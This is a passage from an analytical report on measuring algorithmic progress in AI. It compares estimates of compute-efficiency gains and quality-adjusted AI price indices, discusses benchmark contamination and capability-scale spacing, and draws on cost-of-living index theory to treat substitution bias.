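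Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a measure that is easier to interpret. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, calculates a model's time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human. Whitfill and colleagues' formula is

algorithmic log rate = (log rate of time horizon ÷ γ) − log rate of training compute

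where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon grows when compute grows by 1%. They estimated γ at about 0.45. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, a log rate of 1.19. Dividing by 0.45 gives growth in effective compute of about 2.6 in logs, and physical compute accounts for roughly half of that. The remainder is 1.27, or 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 37.

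This estimate includes the benefits of post-training, unlike the 2024 one. Its weak point is γ, which comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. For most of those models, the researchers inferred the time horizon from benchmark scores instead of measuring it. They advise caution about applying the result more widely.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post on METR's 2026 update, puts recent growth in time horizons at about 10 times a year, up from about 3 before 2024. With γ unchanged and compute growing fivefold a year, the formula would give an algorithmic gain of more than 30 times a year, but that figure is doubtful because γ comes from models without reasoning training. According to the post, growth should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

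### The least compute for a given score

The *Rosetta Stone* paper also tracked minimum compute directly, as a check. Ho and colleagues divided the capability scale into overlapping bands and drew a line through the record-setting models in each. The annual gains ranged from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10. This method relies on so few models that it can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Repeated every month for a year, that fivefold gain would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times.

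Aaron Scher made this approach his main method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks that the company Artificial Analysis calculates. For thresholds five points apart, he fitted a line through the models that had reached each score with less compute than any earlier model. The median gain across thresholds was 16 times a year. A mean of the log rates, using weights he chose by judgment, gave 57 times a year, which he rounds to 60.

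The estimated rate varies greatly by threshold. At a score of 45, the compute needed fell by a factor of 30,000 a year, but the record-setting models were all released within seven months. At 50, it fell by a factor of 2.1 a year, based on only two record-setting models released five weeks apart. The three thresholds with records spanning more than two years give factors of 16, 11 and 9 a year, so the longest series support a figure much closer to 10 than to 60.

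Even some of the long series probably start too high. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model in the data to pass the thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and 20. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already scored 8.3, but it has no compute estimate, so the record for a score of 5 begins with a model far larger than necessary. This exaggerates the later fall. The threshold of 20, which gave the rate of 9, is affected least because it is close to GPT-4's own score.

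One critic attributed the high estimates to Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If such a model is the first to reach a score, almost any successor makes progress look rapid. When Scher repeated the analysis without the two models, the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic then withdrew the claim that they were the main cause, but still thought the drop in the mean was large for the removal of two models, and preferred the median. Scher forecast that the compute needed for a score of 65 would fall 20-fold over the following year, and the critic forecast about 13-fold.

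The critic also suggested reporting separate rates for catching up with inefficient leaders and with efficient ones. A regulator might want both, because the first rate indicates how soon others will have the resources to match a capability that someone reached inefficiently, and the second is closer to the rate at which the best methods improve.

Reasoning models make these gains harder to interpret, because Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning effort. One of his checks compares two Alibaba models released 7.5 months apart. The newer one did better with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because it wrote many more tokens. Scher regards inference costs as minor when the question is whether someone could do serious harm with a model, but they can't be ignored in an economic index.

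Scher's overall estimate for catch-up is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. The estimate includes evidence from other studies, and the interval seems appropriately wide for the data.

### The best scores for a given amount of compute

If algorithms improve this quickly, models with the same training compute should score visibly higher each year. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested this on thousands of open models. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve showing the score that 98% of models with a given pretraining compute should fall below. They then checked whether more than 2% of the models in the next period scored above the curve.

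On four of the benchmarks, which test knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the share stayed within two percentage points of the target. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models kept exceeding the old curve, mostly at high compute. The team then evaluated about 2,400 more models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old curves still held as upper limits, and the main exceptions were again in mathematics.

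This makes a single fast rate harder to justify. But most of the periods lasted only three months, and a gain of 3 times a year is about 1.3 times in three months. The test also depends on which models people release. If a later period contains more poor modifications of existing models, the share above the curve can stay at 2% even though the best recipes have improved. The later evaluations cover a longer time and are harder to dismiss, so progress at fixed compute has probably been much slower on some tasks than on others.

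The results look different when the number of parameters is held fixed. For models with 13 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score rose from 3% to 94% on the mathematics benchmark and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Some of this gain came from additional compute, because developers have been training small models on much more text.

### How much comes from better data

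Anson Ho reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in early 2026. His best guess is that training efficiency improves about 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. He stresses that this estimate might change from day to day. He bases it on several approaches that all indicate rapid progress, and on examples such as the comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b.

He also finds the estimate hard to reconcile with the changes in model design. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which at 10 times a year would mean about a millionfold gain. Their designs don't look different enough to explain that. Scale dependence and better training data are possible explanations.

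Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of the gains come from better training data. AI companies used to train on largely uncurated web pages, but now they filter their text heavily, generate some of it with other models, and pay experts to write questions and worked answers. Millidge estimates that the data companies Scale AI and Surge AI each take in about $1 billion a year, mostly from large AI laboratories. This spending is evidence that laboratories are working to improve their data, but it doesn't show how much compute the data saves.

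The experiment by Patel and Han gives more direct support, since the gain from newer data was about three times the gain from newer model recipes. Studies of released models can't be used to check this ratio. In the 2024 equation, cleaner text and better use of the same text both increase effective data. The fit assigned most of the gain to data efficiency, but Ho reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved it to parameters. The estimate of the total gain was more stable than its division between data and parameters.

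Training data can't yet explain all of the measured progress. Training on the output of a larger model saves a great deal of compute, but some studies tried to exclude models trained this way and still found rapid progress. In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, including these models slightly lowered the estimated rate of progress, from a factor of 6 a year to a factor of 5.

Training on data chosen to resemble benchmark questions could also raise scores more than it raises general ability. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading laboratories report with benchmarks they don't report. Models scored only 0.12 capability units higher on the reported ones, equivalent to a few months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. The inflation therefore seems too small to explain the fast rates, although neither set of benchmarks measures practical usefulness directly.

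### What the laboratories disclose

Outsiders don't know how much compute most leading models used. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that the companies could publish those figures right away. The missing figures can shift the estimates as well as make them less precise. For example, Scher's series at Grok 3's level starts with Grok 3 because there is no good compute estimate for OpenAI's o1, which may have reached that level earlier and with less compute.

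Information on post-training is even scarcer. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If these are ECI scores, as seems likely, the gap equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. Much of the gap came from reinforcement learning, so a study of pretraining loss would not detect it. Scher counts the capability gained in post-training but generally not the compute used for it. He believes the omitted compute is below 10% of pretraining compute for most of the models he studies, with exceptions such as Grok 4.

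The companies' own statements are mostly informal. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessing "maybe ~4x/year" in 2025. Anthropic has also given an unexplained figure of 3 times a year for post-training, which it called an informal estimate.

In late 2026, OpenAI published a more useful series, the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to it. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times faster. Larger training runs also reduce loss, so algorithms didn't necessarily improve seven times faster. Calculating a compute-equivalent gain would require the compute used for each model and the slope of OpenAI's scaling curve.

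Anthropic has also reported signs of acceleration, saying in a securities filing that it might soon reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. To meet the threshold, overall capabilities must improve at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's investigation of the company that Anthropic has already crossed it.

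If capability improved twice as fast while compute growth stayed the same, the measured log rate of algorithmic progress would more than double. The best models in the *Rosetta Stone* data improved by 0.55 units a year overall. With k at 0.168 and compute growing fivefold a year, that pace implies algorithmic progress of about 5 times a year, and doubling it to 1.1 units would imply about 140 times. k is unlikely to stay constant through such a change, so estimates from 2025 are a poor basis for projecting progress in 2027.

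### The estimates on a common scale

The table converts all the estimates to annual gains and log rates. It includes *The Price of Progress* (2025), which infers efficiency from the prices of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware.

| Estimate | Period of data | Annual gain | Range | Log rate (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, image recognition | decade to 2022 | 2.5 | 1.4–8 (95% interval) | 0.9 (0.3–2.1) |
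| Ho and colleagues, 2024, text prediction | 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95% interval) | 1.0 (0.6–1.8) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 2023–2025 | 6 | 1–50 (across families) | 1.8 (0–3.9) |
| Same, models with the best recipes | 2023–2025 | 9 | 3–40 (across families) | 2.2 (1.1–3.7) |
| Same, slope from all models | 2023–2025 | 2.7 | 1.1–6.5 (95% interval) | 1.0 (0.1–1.9) |
| Same, ordinary regression | 2023–2025 | 20 | 7–40 (95% interval) | 3.0 (1.9–3.7) |
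| Same, least compute for a score | 2023–2025 | 10 | 2–400 (across bands) | 2.3 (0.7–6.0) |
| MIRI, median threshold | 2023–2025 | 16 | 2–30,000 (across thresholds) | 2.8 (0.7–10.3) |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 2023–2025 | 57 | as above | 4.0 |
| MIRI, overall judgment | 2023–2025 and forecast | 20 | 2–200 (80% interval) | 3.0 (0.7–5.3) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, time horizons | 2019–2025 | 3.5 | 1.9–37 (95% interval) | 1.3 (0.7–3.6) |
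| *The Price of Progress*, open-model prices | to 2025 | 3 | none | 1.1 |
| Amodei's guess | 2025 | 4 | none | 1.4 |
| Anson Ho's judgment for Epoch AI | to early 2026 | 10 | 2–50 (80% interval) | 2.3 (0.7–3.9) |

The estimates differ partly because the studies define what they measure differently. The 2024 text study covers only pretraining, whereas the capability studies include much of the benefit of post-training. Scher measures catch-up, which starts from the first model to reach a given score, even if that model used compute inefficiently. In the 2025 data, the gain rises from 6 to 9 when the estimate uses the models with the best recipes for their compute instead of the most capable models.

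Part of the gap between the 2024 study and the later ones probably comes from the periods they cover, because the 2024 study's data end before reasoning models appeared. Time horizons and capability scores both suggest faster progress since 2024. No study has applied the same method and definition to both periods with good compute data, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

Much of the remaining spread comes from noise and choices of method. The 2025 paper's estimates for the most capable models range from 2.7 to 20 times a year, mainly because they use different values of k with the same capability scores. Scher's thresholds differ by a factor of more than 10,000, far more than any plausible difference in progress between neighbouring scores.

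Agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks. The 2025 paper, Scher's analysis and the time-horizon study all use Epoch AI's compute estimates, and two of the three take a slope from Llama 3.1. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the 2024 study, Amodei and *The Price of Progress* give nearly the same rate, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. But the 2024 study measures the compute needed to predict text, Amodei's figure is an executive's guess, and *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running a model. These quantities could easily change at different rates.

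## What market prices of AI show

So far, the only full hedonic indices for AI track prices. Companies publish what they charge to use a model but mostly keep their training budgets secret, so price data are much more plentiful than compute data. The price indices also depend on capability scales made from benchmark scores, as a compute index would, and they show how such a scale can distort an index.

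Prices can't simply stand in for compute, though. The price of a token is the FLOP needed to produce it, times the cost of a FLOP, times the seller's markup. In logarithms,

change in price = change in FLOP per token + change in cost per FLOP + change in markup

Of the factors that set the price of a token, only the FLOP per token depends on algorithms, and it measures the compute used to run a model, not to train it. The cost of a FLOP includes the chip maker's margin and falls as chips improve. Prices may also fall without any technical progress, because markups shrink when rivals appear and a company can sell at a loss to win customers.

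### An index built from archived web pages

*The Price of Intelligence*, by Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, contains the most detailed price index. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, covering February 2024 to August 2026. Nearly all the prices come from old copies of pricing pages in the Internet Archive. Each price is for a million tokens, of which the customer sends three-quarters and the model writes one-quarter. These are list prices, and the public record doesn't show the discounts that large customers negotiate.

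The capability scale uses 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks. Its equation is close to that of the ECI. Ten of the benchmarks are anchors, with enough scores from both before and after July 2024 to link older models with newer ones. Zhu estimated the anchors' difficulties and slopes first and held them fixed while fitting the other 54 benchmarks. This prevents a new benchmark with few scores from distorting the scale, but any defect in an anchor affects every model's capability estimate.

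Zhu then ran time-dummy regressions of log price on capability over moving 13-month windows. The first window runs from February 2024 to February 2025, and the index uses only its last monthly change, from January to February 2025. The next window starts and ends a month later and gives the change from February to March. Splicing 18 of these changes together produces an index from January 2025 to July 2026.

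Over that period the hedonic index fell at a log rate of 0.51 a year, or about 40%, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89. The matched-model index fell at only 0.07. Zhu splits the fall in the hedonic index into a price term and a quality term. The price term is the change in the average posted price of the models on sale, which rose at a log rate of 0.07 a year. The quality term is the rise in average capability multiplied by the regression's slope, and it lowered the index by 0.58 a year. The entire fall therefore comes from better models rather than lower prices.

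The decline was also very uneven, with half of it occurring in February and September 2025. In September, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, two small and cheap models from OpenAI, accounted for about 43% and 21% of the change. Models that were already on sale contributed almost nothing in either month. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026. Starting the series one month later would lower the annual rate from 0.51 to 0.43. The annual rate is a poor basis for a forecast because the series is so short and uneven.

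The first version of the paper gave a faster rate, 0.73, as its main result. That figure includes August 2026, the only month with prices from live web pages instead of archived ones, so Zhu now reports it only to show how much the choice of months matters. The live pages listed different products. Of July's 295 listings, 286 disappeared, and 233 of August's 242 were new. The 203 models priced in both months had a median price change of zero, so the apparent fall in prices came from the change of source. Anyone who builds a compute index from several databases could make the same mistake.

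Zhu withdrew the first version's result for the price of a completed task. That price depends on how many tokens a model writes, which Artificial Analysis had counted only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all earlier months. In the revised paper, one version of the per-task index rises by 0.31 a year, another rises by 0.79 and a third falls by 0.48. All three intervals include zero.

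### Three treatments of error

Each model's capability is an estimate, with a standard error of about 0.135 on Zhu's scale for a typical model and more than 3 for the worst-measured one. Zhu treated this error in three ways.

The simplest is to use each estimate as if it were exact. This gives a fall of 0.89 a year.

Before seeing the results, Zhu had chosen another method, plausible values. It draws 20 possible capabilities for each model from the range consistent with its benchmark scores, calculates the index for each set of draws, and combines the results. Because the draws ignore prices, they add random variation in capability that is unrelated to price. This flattens the slope to about 0.61 of its value with exact estimates. The same rise in capability is then worth less, so this method gives the lowest rate, 0.51.

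Regression calibration moves each model's estimated capability towards the average of the models that entered the market in the same month. The estimate keeps a fraction τ²/(τ² + s²) of its distance from that average, where s is its standard error and τ² is the variance of true capability around the average. With τ² at 0.275, an estimate with a standard error of 0.135 keeps 94% of its distance, while one with a standard error of 1 keeps 22%. The result is a fall of 0.75 a year, or between 0.63 and 0.79 with other choices of average.

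This last result is odd, because correcting for random error should make the slope steeper, but here it lowered the median slope from 1.00 to 0.82. That suggests that the errors, or the relation between price and capability, don't have the simple form the correction assumes. Zhu doesn't know which treatment is right for these data, so the size of the fall is more uncertain than any one of the three intervals suggests.

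### When test questions leak

Contamination occurs when benchmark questions end up in a model's training data. The model can then answer from memory and score above its real ability. Old benchmarks are more likely to be in a newer model's training data, so contamination can look like progress. In a price index, it would make quality-adjusted prices appear to fall faster than they really did. In a compute index, it would exaggerate algorithmic progress, because newer models would seem to get more capability from the same FLOP.

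Zhu planned to detect contamination by comparing models released before and after each benchmark's publication. Seven of the ten anchor benchmarks are older than nearly all the models in the data, so they had almost no earlier models to compare. Zhu also tested whether models of equal estimated capability score differently on a benchmark depending on their release year, correcting for scores that bunch up near 100%. Six of the nine anchors with enough data failed this test: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge.

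These failures are consistent with contamination but don't prove it. Models from different years also differ in design, and a benchmark may suit one design better. The source of the scores may matter too, since developers reported 40% of the anchor scores but only 19% of the others.

Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six suspect anchors. This changed the price index a great deal but hardly changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders.

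| Treatment of error | Annual log fall, all ten anchors | Annual log fall, six removed | Share of quality term kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 | 0.34 | 71% |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 | 0.35 | 52% |
| Estimates taken as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 47% |

With estimates taken as exact, removing the six suspect benchmarks halved the slope of price against capability. Average capability rose by 1.48 standard deviations with the six and 1.55 without them, so they had not exaggerated the improvement in newer models.

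This can happen without any change in the ranking. For example, suppose a weak model costs $1 and a strong one costs $4 in January, and a model better than both is released at $4 in December.

| | Weak model | Strong model | December model | Fall in price at constant quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 75% |
| Scale B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 50% |

Scales A and B put the models in the same order but imply different price declines. On scale A, one unit of capability quadruples the price in January. The December model is one unit better than the strong model at the same price, so the price at constant quality has fallen to a quarter. On scale B, the weak and strong models are two units apart, so one unit only doubles the price. The December model is still one unit better than the strong one, so the price at constant quality has fallen by only half.

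Removing six of the ten anchor benchmarks also reversed the trend in the slope. With all ten, and with estimates taken as exact, the slope fell from 1.24 to 0.63 over the period. With the remaining four, it rose from 0.27 to 0.49. Whether buyers came to pay less or more for extra capability therefore depends on which benchmarks link the old models to the new.

The lower rates aren't necessarily correct. Removing six anchors also removes much of the information that connects the two halves of the scale, so the new distances may be worse. The four remaining anchors aren't clearly clean either. Zhu's original before-and-after test could examine only three anchors, all of them among these four, and according to the paper's appendix all three failed. With plausible values, the difference between the two sets of anchors is also small enough to be due to chance.

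Other checks of the scale would not have revealed the problem. Zhu's capability scores rise with release date, have a rank correlation of 0.93 with the ECI, and agree less closely with human users' preferences. As Zhu points out, almost any competent measure of capability would pass such checks, and they all compare rankings, which don't measure how far apart the models are.

### The price of a fixed score

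Other researchers avoid a capability scale by fixing a score on one benchmark and tracking the lowest cost of reaching it. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman and Emberson, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, does this for five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. It measures the cost of an answer by including the number of tokens a model writes. Since 2023, the cost of a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year.

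Roodman and Bye (2026) explain in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the rate depends heavily on how new the level of performance is. When a model first reaches a level, the cost falls 75-fold per year, but two years later it falls only 4.7-fold per year. They suggest the early fall is faster because developers can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. In their most striking example of the early fall, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall.

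The type of test matters less. Costs fell 7 to 10 times a year on game-based puzzles and 16 to 19 times on mathematics.

In *The Price of Progress*, Hans Gundlach and three colleagues at MIT take an intermediate approach. They calculated what it cost to run each model on a benchmark between April 2024 and November 2025, then regressed the log of that cost on the score and the date. Their main sample contains only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The estimate for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified is 4.7, but with only 13 data points, the confidence interval includes no fall.

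The study also estimates how much of the fall in price is due to algorithms. Anyone can download and run an open model, so its sellers have little room for a markup. Gundlach and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of competition by comparing the trend for closed models with the trend for open ones. To isolate the effect of algorithms, they divide the open-model trend by the fall in hardware costs, which they put at 30% a year.

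| Step | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Annual fall, all models | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |
| Annual fall, open models only | 4.6 times | 4.7 times |
| After removing cheaper hardware | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| Share of the log rate left to algorithms | 70% | 48% |

The two results agree well, at about 3, but the steps used to derive them are uncertain. If closed developers' methods improved faster than open developers' methods, some of what the study attributes to competition is algorithmic progress. On AIME, restricting the sample from all models to open ones removes more than a third of the total.

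The hardware figure is also questionable. Gundlach and colleagues cite an analysis whose title gives a 30% annual improvement in performance per dollar. That is a smaller change than a 30% fall in cost, and using it would raise the algorithmic gain to about 3.5. More recent figures from Epoch AI would lower the gain. In that data, the performance per dollar of the chips sold each quarter has risen 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. Nearly all of the improvement came after mid-2024, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. Dividing by 1.91 would leave an algorithmic gain of about 2.4, which is probably too low because providers still run many older chips.

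The choice of models matters more than either correction. Among all open models, including those that earlier models had beaten, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year. Hardware costs fell faster than that, so correcting for them would leave no algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that many of these models were built for other purposes, such as speed, and so look inefficient on this test. This seems plausible, but it means that the factor of 3 describes the best models for their price, not the typical model.

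It also covers algorithmic progress in a broad sense, including better data and distillation, and some of the saving may have come from using more compute to train small models.

### Two indices for national statistics

Zhu describes a quality-adjusted price index that André and colleagues at the OECD published in 2025. It uses the characteristics, prices and providers of models and covers several kinds of AI, not just text. The index fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, a log rate of decline of 0.88 a year, which is close to the top of Zhu's range. This agreement may well be a coincidence, because the two indices cover different products and have only one month in common.

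*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, tries a simpler adjustment as a proof of concept. It divides the launch price of each leading model from March 2023 to March 2026 by the model's ECI score. The trend in prices is a fall of 0.28 a year in logs before the adjustment and 0.49 after it. The gap of 0.21 is the paper's estimate of what ordinary price statistics miss.

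The scores that the draft describes are too low to produce a gap that large. Dividing the price by the score lowers the yearly change in log price by the yearly growth in the log of the score. The draft puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 130 and has capability rising by 8 points a year at first and 15 later. From 130, a rise of 8 points adds 0.06 to the log, and 15 points adds 0.11. Even the faster pace produces only about half of the reported gap.

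The draft's table of index values suggests the cause. The ratio of each model's two index values equals GPT-4's score divided by that model's score. GPT-5 has a score of 150 and index values of 13.3 and 7.6, so GPT-4's score must have been about 86. The same calculation gives the newest model a score of roughly 160, and growth from 86 to 160 would indeed produce a gap of 0.21. But working backwards from 130 in June 2024 at the stated pace gives GPT-4 a score of about 120 in March 2023, which would make the gap about 0.1.

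The ECI has an arbitrary zero, so any gap calculated by dividing by the score is also arbitrary. Correcting the starting score would not fix this.

### Why the rates differ so much

The table converts the estimates to annual log rates of decline. A rate of 0.69 means prices halve each year, and a rate of 2.3 means they fall tenfold.

| Index | Period | Annual log fall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Intelligence*, matched models | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | 0.07 | none |
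| Same, hedonic, main estimate | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | 0.51 | 0.11–0.89 (95% interval) |
| Same, hedonic, all treatments and anchor sets | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | none | 0.34–0.89 (central estimates) |
| Same, cheapest model above a fixed capability | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | 0.46 or 0.84 | two capability levels |
| Same, 56 models with usage data, unweighted | 2025 | 1.94 | 1.05–2.80 (95% interval) |
| Same, weighted by use | 2025 | 3.07 | 1.70–4.06 (95% interval) |
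| OECD, several kinds of AI | Mar 2023–Jan 2025 | 0.88 | none |
| Bontadini and colleagues, unadjusted price | Mar 2023–Mar 2026 | 0.28 | −0.06–0.62 (95% interval) |
| Same, divided by ECI | Mar 2023–Mar 2026 | 0.49 | 0.15–0.83 (95% interval) |
| *The Price of Progress*, GPQA Diamond | Apr 2024–Nov 2025 | 1.67 | 0.90–2.45 (90% interval) |
| Same, AIME | Apr 2024–Nov 2025 | 2.46 | 1.66–3.25 (90% interval) |
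| Same, SWE-bench Verified | Apr 2024–Nov 2025 | 1.54 | −0.39–3.47 (90% interval) |
| Same, share due to algorithms | Apr 2024–Nov 2025 | 1.2 | 0.3–2.1 (both benchmarks, 90% intervals) |
| Roodman, fixed scores | since 2023 | 2.56 | 1.9–2.9 (by type of test) |
| Same, newly reached score | since 2023 | 4.3 | none |
| Same, two years later | since 2023 | 1.5 | none |

The main hedonic estimate and the cheapest-model estimates differ by a factor of five in logs, partly because the hedonic estimate tracks the average price of equally capable models rather than the lowest. Suppose 99 equally capable models cost $10 per million tokens and a new one costs $1. The lowest price has fallen by 90%, a log change of 2.3, but the average log price of all 100 models is only 0.023 lower. A hedonic index without sales weights gives the new model the same influence as each of the other 99, which a careful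 buyer would now ignore.

The lowest price also tends to fall because more models are on sale. In January 2025, 14 of Zhu's models were above that month's median capability, and by July 2026 there were 268. Even if prices were random draws from a fixed distribution, the cheapest of 268 models would usually cost less than the cheapest of 14. The buyer does save money, but that doesn't mean any particular way of producing the model has become cheaper.

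This can't explain the whole gap, because Zhu followed the cheapest models too. Their prices fell by 0.46 a year for models above the January 2025 median and 0.84 for those in the top quarter, both far below Roodman's 2.56. Zhu measures the price of a token, while Roodman measures the cost of an answer at each model's cheapest reasoning setting. Zhu's levels of capability were also modest even by the standards of January 2025, and prices fall more slowly for established levels than for new ones. Zhu has per-task prices for only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's list of the cheapest, so neither series is a good test of the other.

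Zhu's small sample with usage data suggests that the choice of models matters a great deal. For 56 models that customers used through the marketplace OpenRouter in 2025, the hedonic index fell by 1.94 a year unweighted and 3.07 a year weighted by use. Those rates overlap with Roodman's. Part of the difference from the main estimate comes from the period, since the main index also fell faster in 2025. Zhu also used a single regression for the 56 models instead of moving windows. Still, the price that matters to buyers has probably fallen faster than 0.51 a year, though it isn't clear how much faster from one marketplace in one year.

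A time-dummy regression also averages cost trends that differ by level of quality into a single rate. *The Price of Progress* reports that costs fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and by a factor of 1.7 for the lowest. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer.

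### What carries over to compute

Anyone building an index of training compute would have to make the same choice between an average and a frontier. A regulator who wants to know how little compute a dangerous model needs should track the most efficient training recipes, because an average over every released model would respond too slowly. But a frontier series is based on few models and changes with the level chosen, as Scher's thresholds did for training compute.

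The audit's lesson about distances matters more for compute than for prices. In the *Rosetta Stone* data, an improvement of 0.55 capability units a year implied algorithmic progress of about 5 times a year. In logs, this is effective compute growth of 3.3 minus physical compute growth of 1.6.

Suppose a different set of benchmarks kept the yearly improvement at 0.55 but changed the spacing of the scale, so that 1/k, the log compute needed per unit of capability, fell as Zhu's price slope did.

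| Value of 1/k | Log growth in effective compute | Left for algorithms | Algorithmic gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.3 | 1.7 | 5 times |
| 71% of original | 2.3 | 0.7 | 2 times |
| Half of original | 1.6 | almost 0 | almost none |

Halving the slope roughly halved the fall in Zhu's price index, because posted prices had barely changed and nearly all of the fall came from the quality term. In the compute index, the same change would reduce estimated algorithmic progress to zero, because the growth in physical compute is subtracted from a much smaller total.

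This is an illustration, not an estimate of the error in the ECI, whose spacing may be more robust than that of Zhu's scale. But the high rank correlation between the two scales is not evidence either way. Uneven spacing could also be one reason k is so much lower for LLaMA 3.1 than for the earlier LLaMA models, which are less capable and so sit on a different part of the scale.

A compute index therefore needs at least two versions of its capability scale, including one without the benchmarks most likely to have leaked, and the published series should include the rate of progress under each. The index's maker can also check the spacing of the scale with controlled training runs, which Zhu could not do with prices. Where possible, the maker can rely on capability levels that both the old and the new recipe have reached.

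## How substitution between inputs distorts the index

Even with a perfect capability scale, the index's designers would have to decide which compute to count. Developers can reach the same score by training a model for longer, by letting it write more before it answers, or by training it on the output of a stronger model. If the index counts only training compute, it rises whenever developers replace some of it with another input. Price statisticians call a related error substitution bias.

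### Beef, chicken and the cost of living

The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996) explains the bias with the example of a shopper who buys a pound of beef and a pound of chicken at $1 each. When beef rises to $1.60 and chicken falls to $0.80, she buys 0.8 pounds of beef and 2 pounds of chicken. Her old basket now costs 20% more, so a fixed-basket index rises by 20%. That overstates her loss, because she can switch to chicken. The Fisher index rises by only 11%.

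Alexander Konüs had defined the quantity that such formulas try to approximate in 1924. His cost-of-living index is

e(p1, u) / e(p0, u)

where e(p, u) is the least spending that achieves a standard of living u at prices p. If u is the shopper's original standard of living, the index can't rise faster than the cost of her old basket, since she could always go on buying it.

The US Senate Finance Committee had appointed the commission to review the consumer price index (CPI), which determines yearly increases in Social Security pensions. The commission estimated that the CPI overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. Substitution accounted for 0.4 of the 1.1 points. Switching between categories, such as beef and chicken, contributed 0.15 points, and switching within a category, such as from one kind of apple to another,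 added 0.25.

A decade after the Boskin Commission reported, Robert Gordon, one of its members, concluded in *The Boskin Commission Report* that the commission had greatly underestimated the bias from substitution between categories. The official chained CPI, whose weights follow buyers' choices, had been growing over 0.4 percentage points a year more slowly than the ordinary CPI. A later review by Brent Moulton, described in Brookings' *Measuring inflation*, found that the statistical office had substantially reduced the bias within categories but had not dealt with the bias between them.

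An index of training compute is cruder than a fixed-basket index because it counts only one input, like a cost-of-living index that counts only beef. A shopper who buys 20% less beef may have replaced it with other food, so we can't conclude that she could live on 20% less. Similarly, a training-only index overstates progress when developers switch from training compute to other inputs, and understates it when they switch towards training compute.

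### The least compute for a given ability

The counterpart of Konüs's index starts from the least total compute that reaches a performance level q and then produces n answers:

M(q, n) = the minimum of T + n × i + S

Here T is the compute used to train the model, i is the inference compute per answer, and S is this model's share of the compute that other models used to help train it. Developers can choose any combination of the three that reaches q with the methods of their time. The gain between two periods is M in the earlier period divided by M in the later one.

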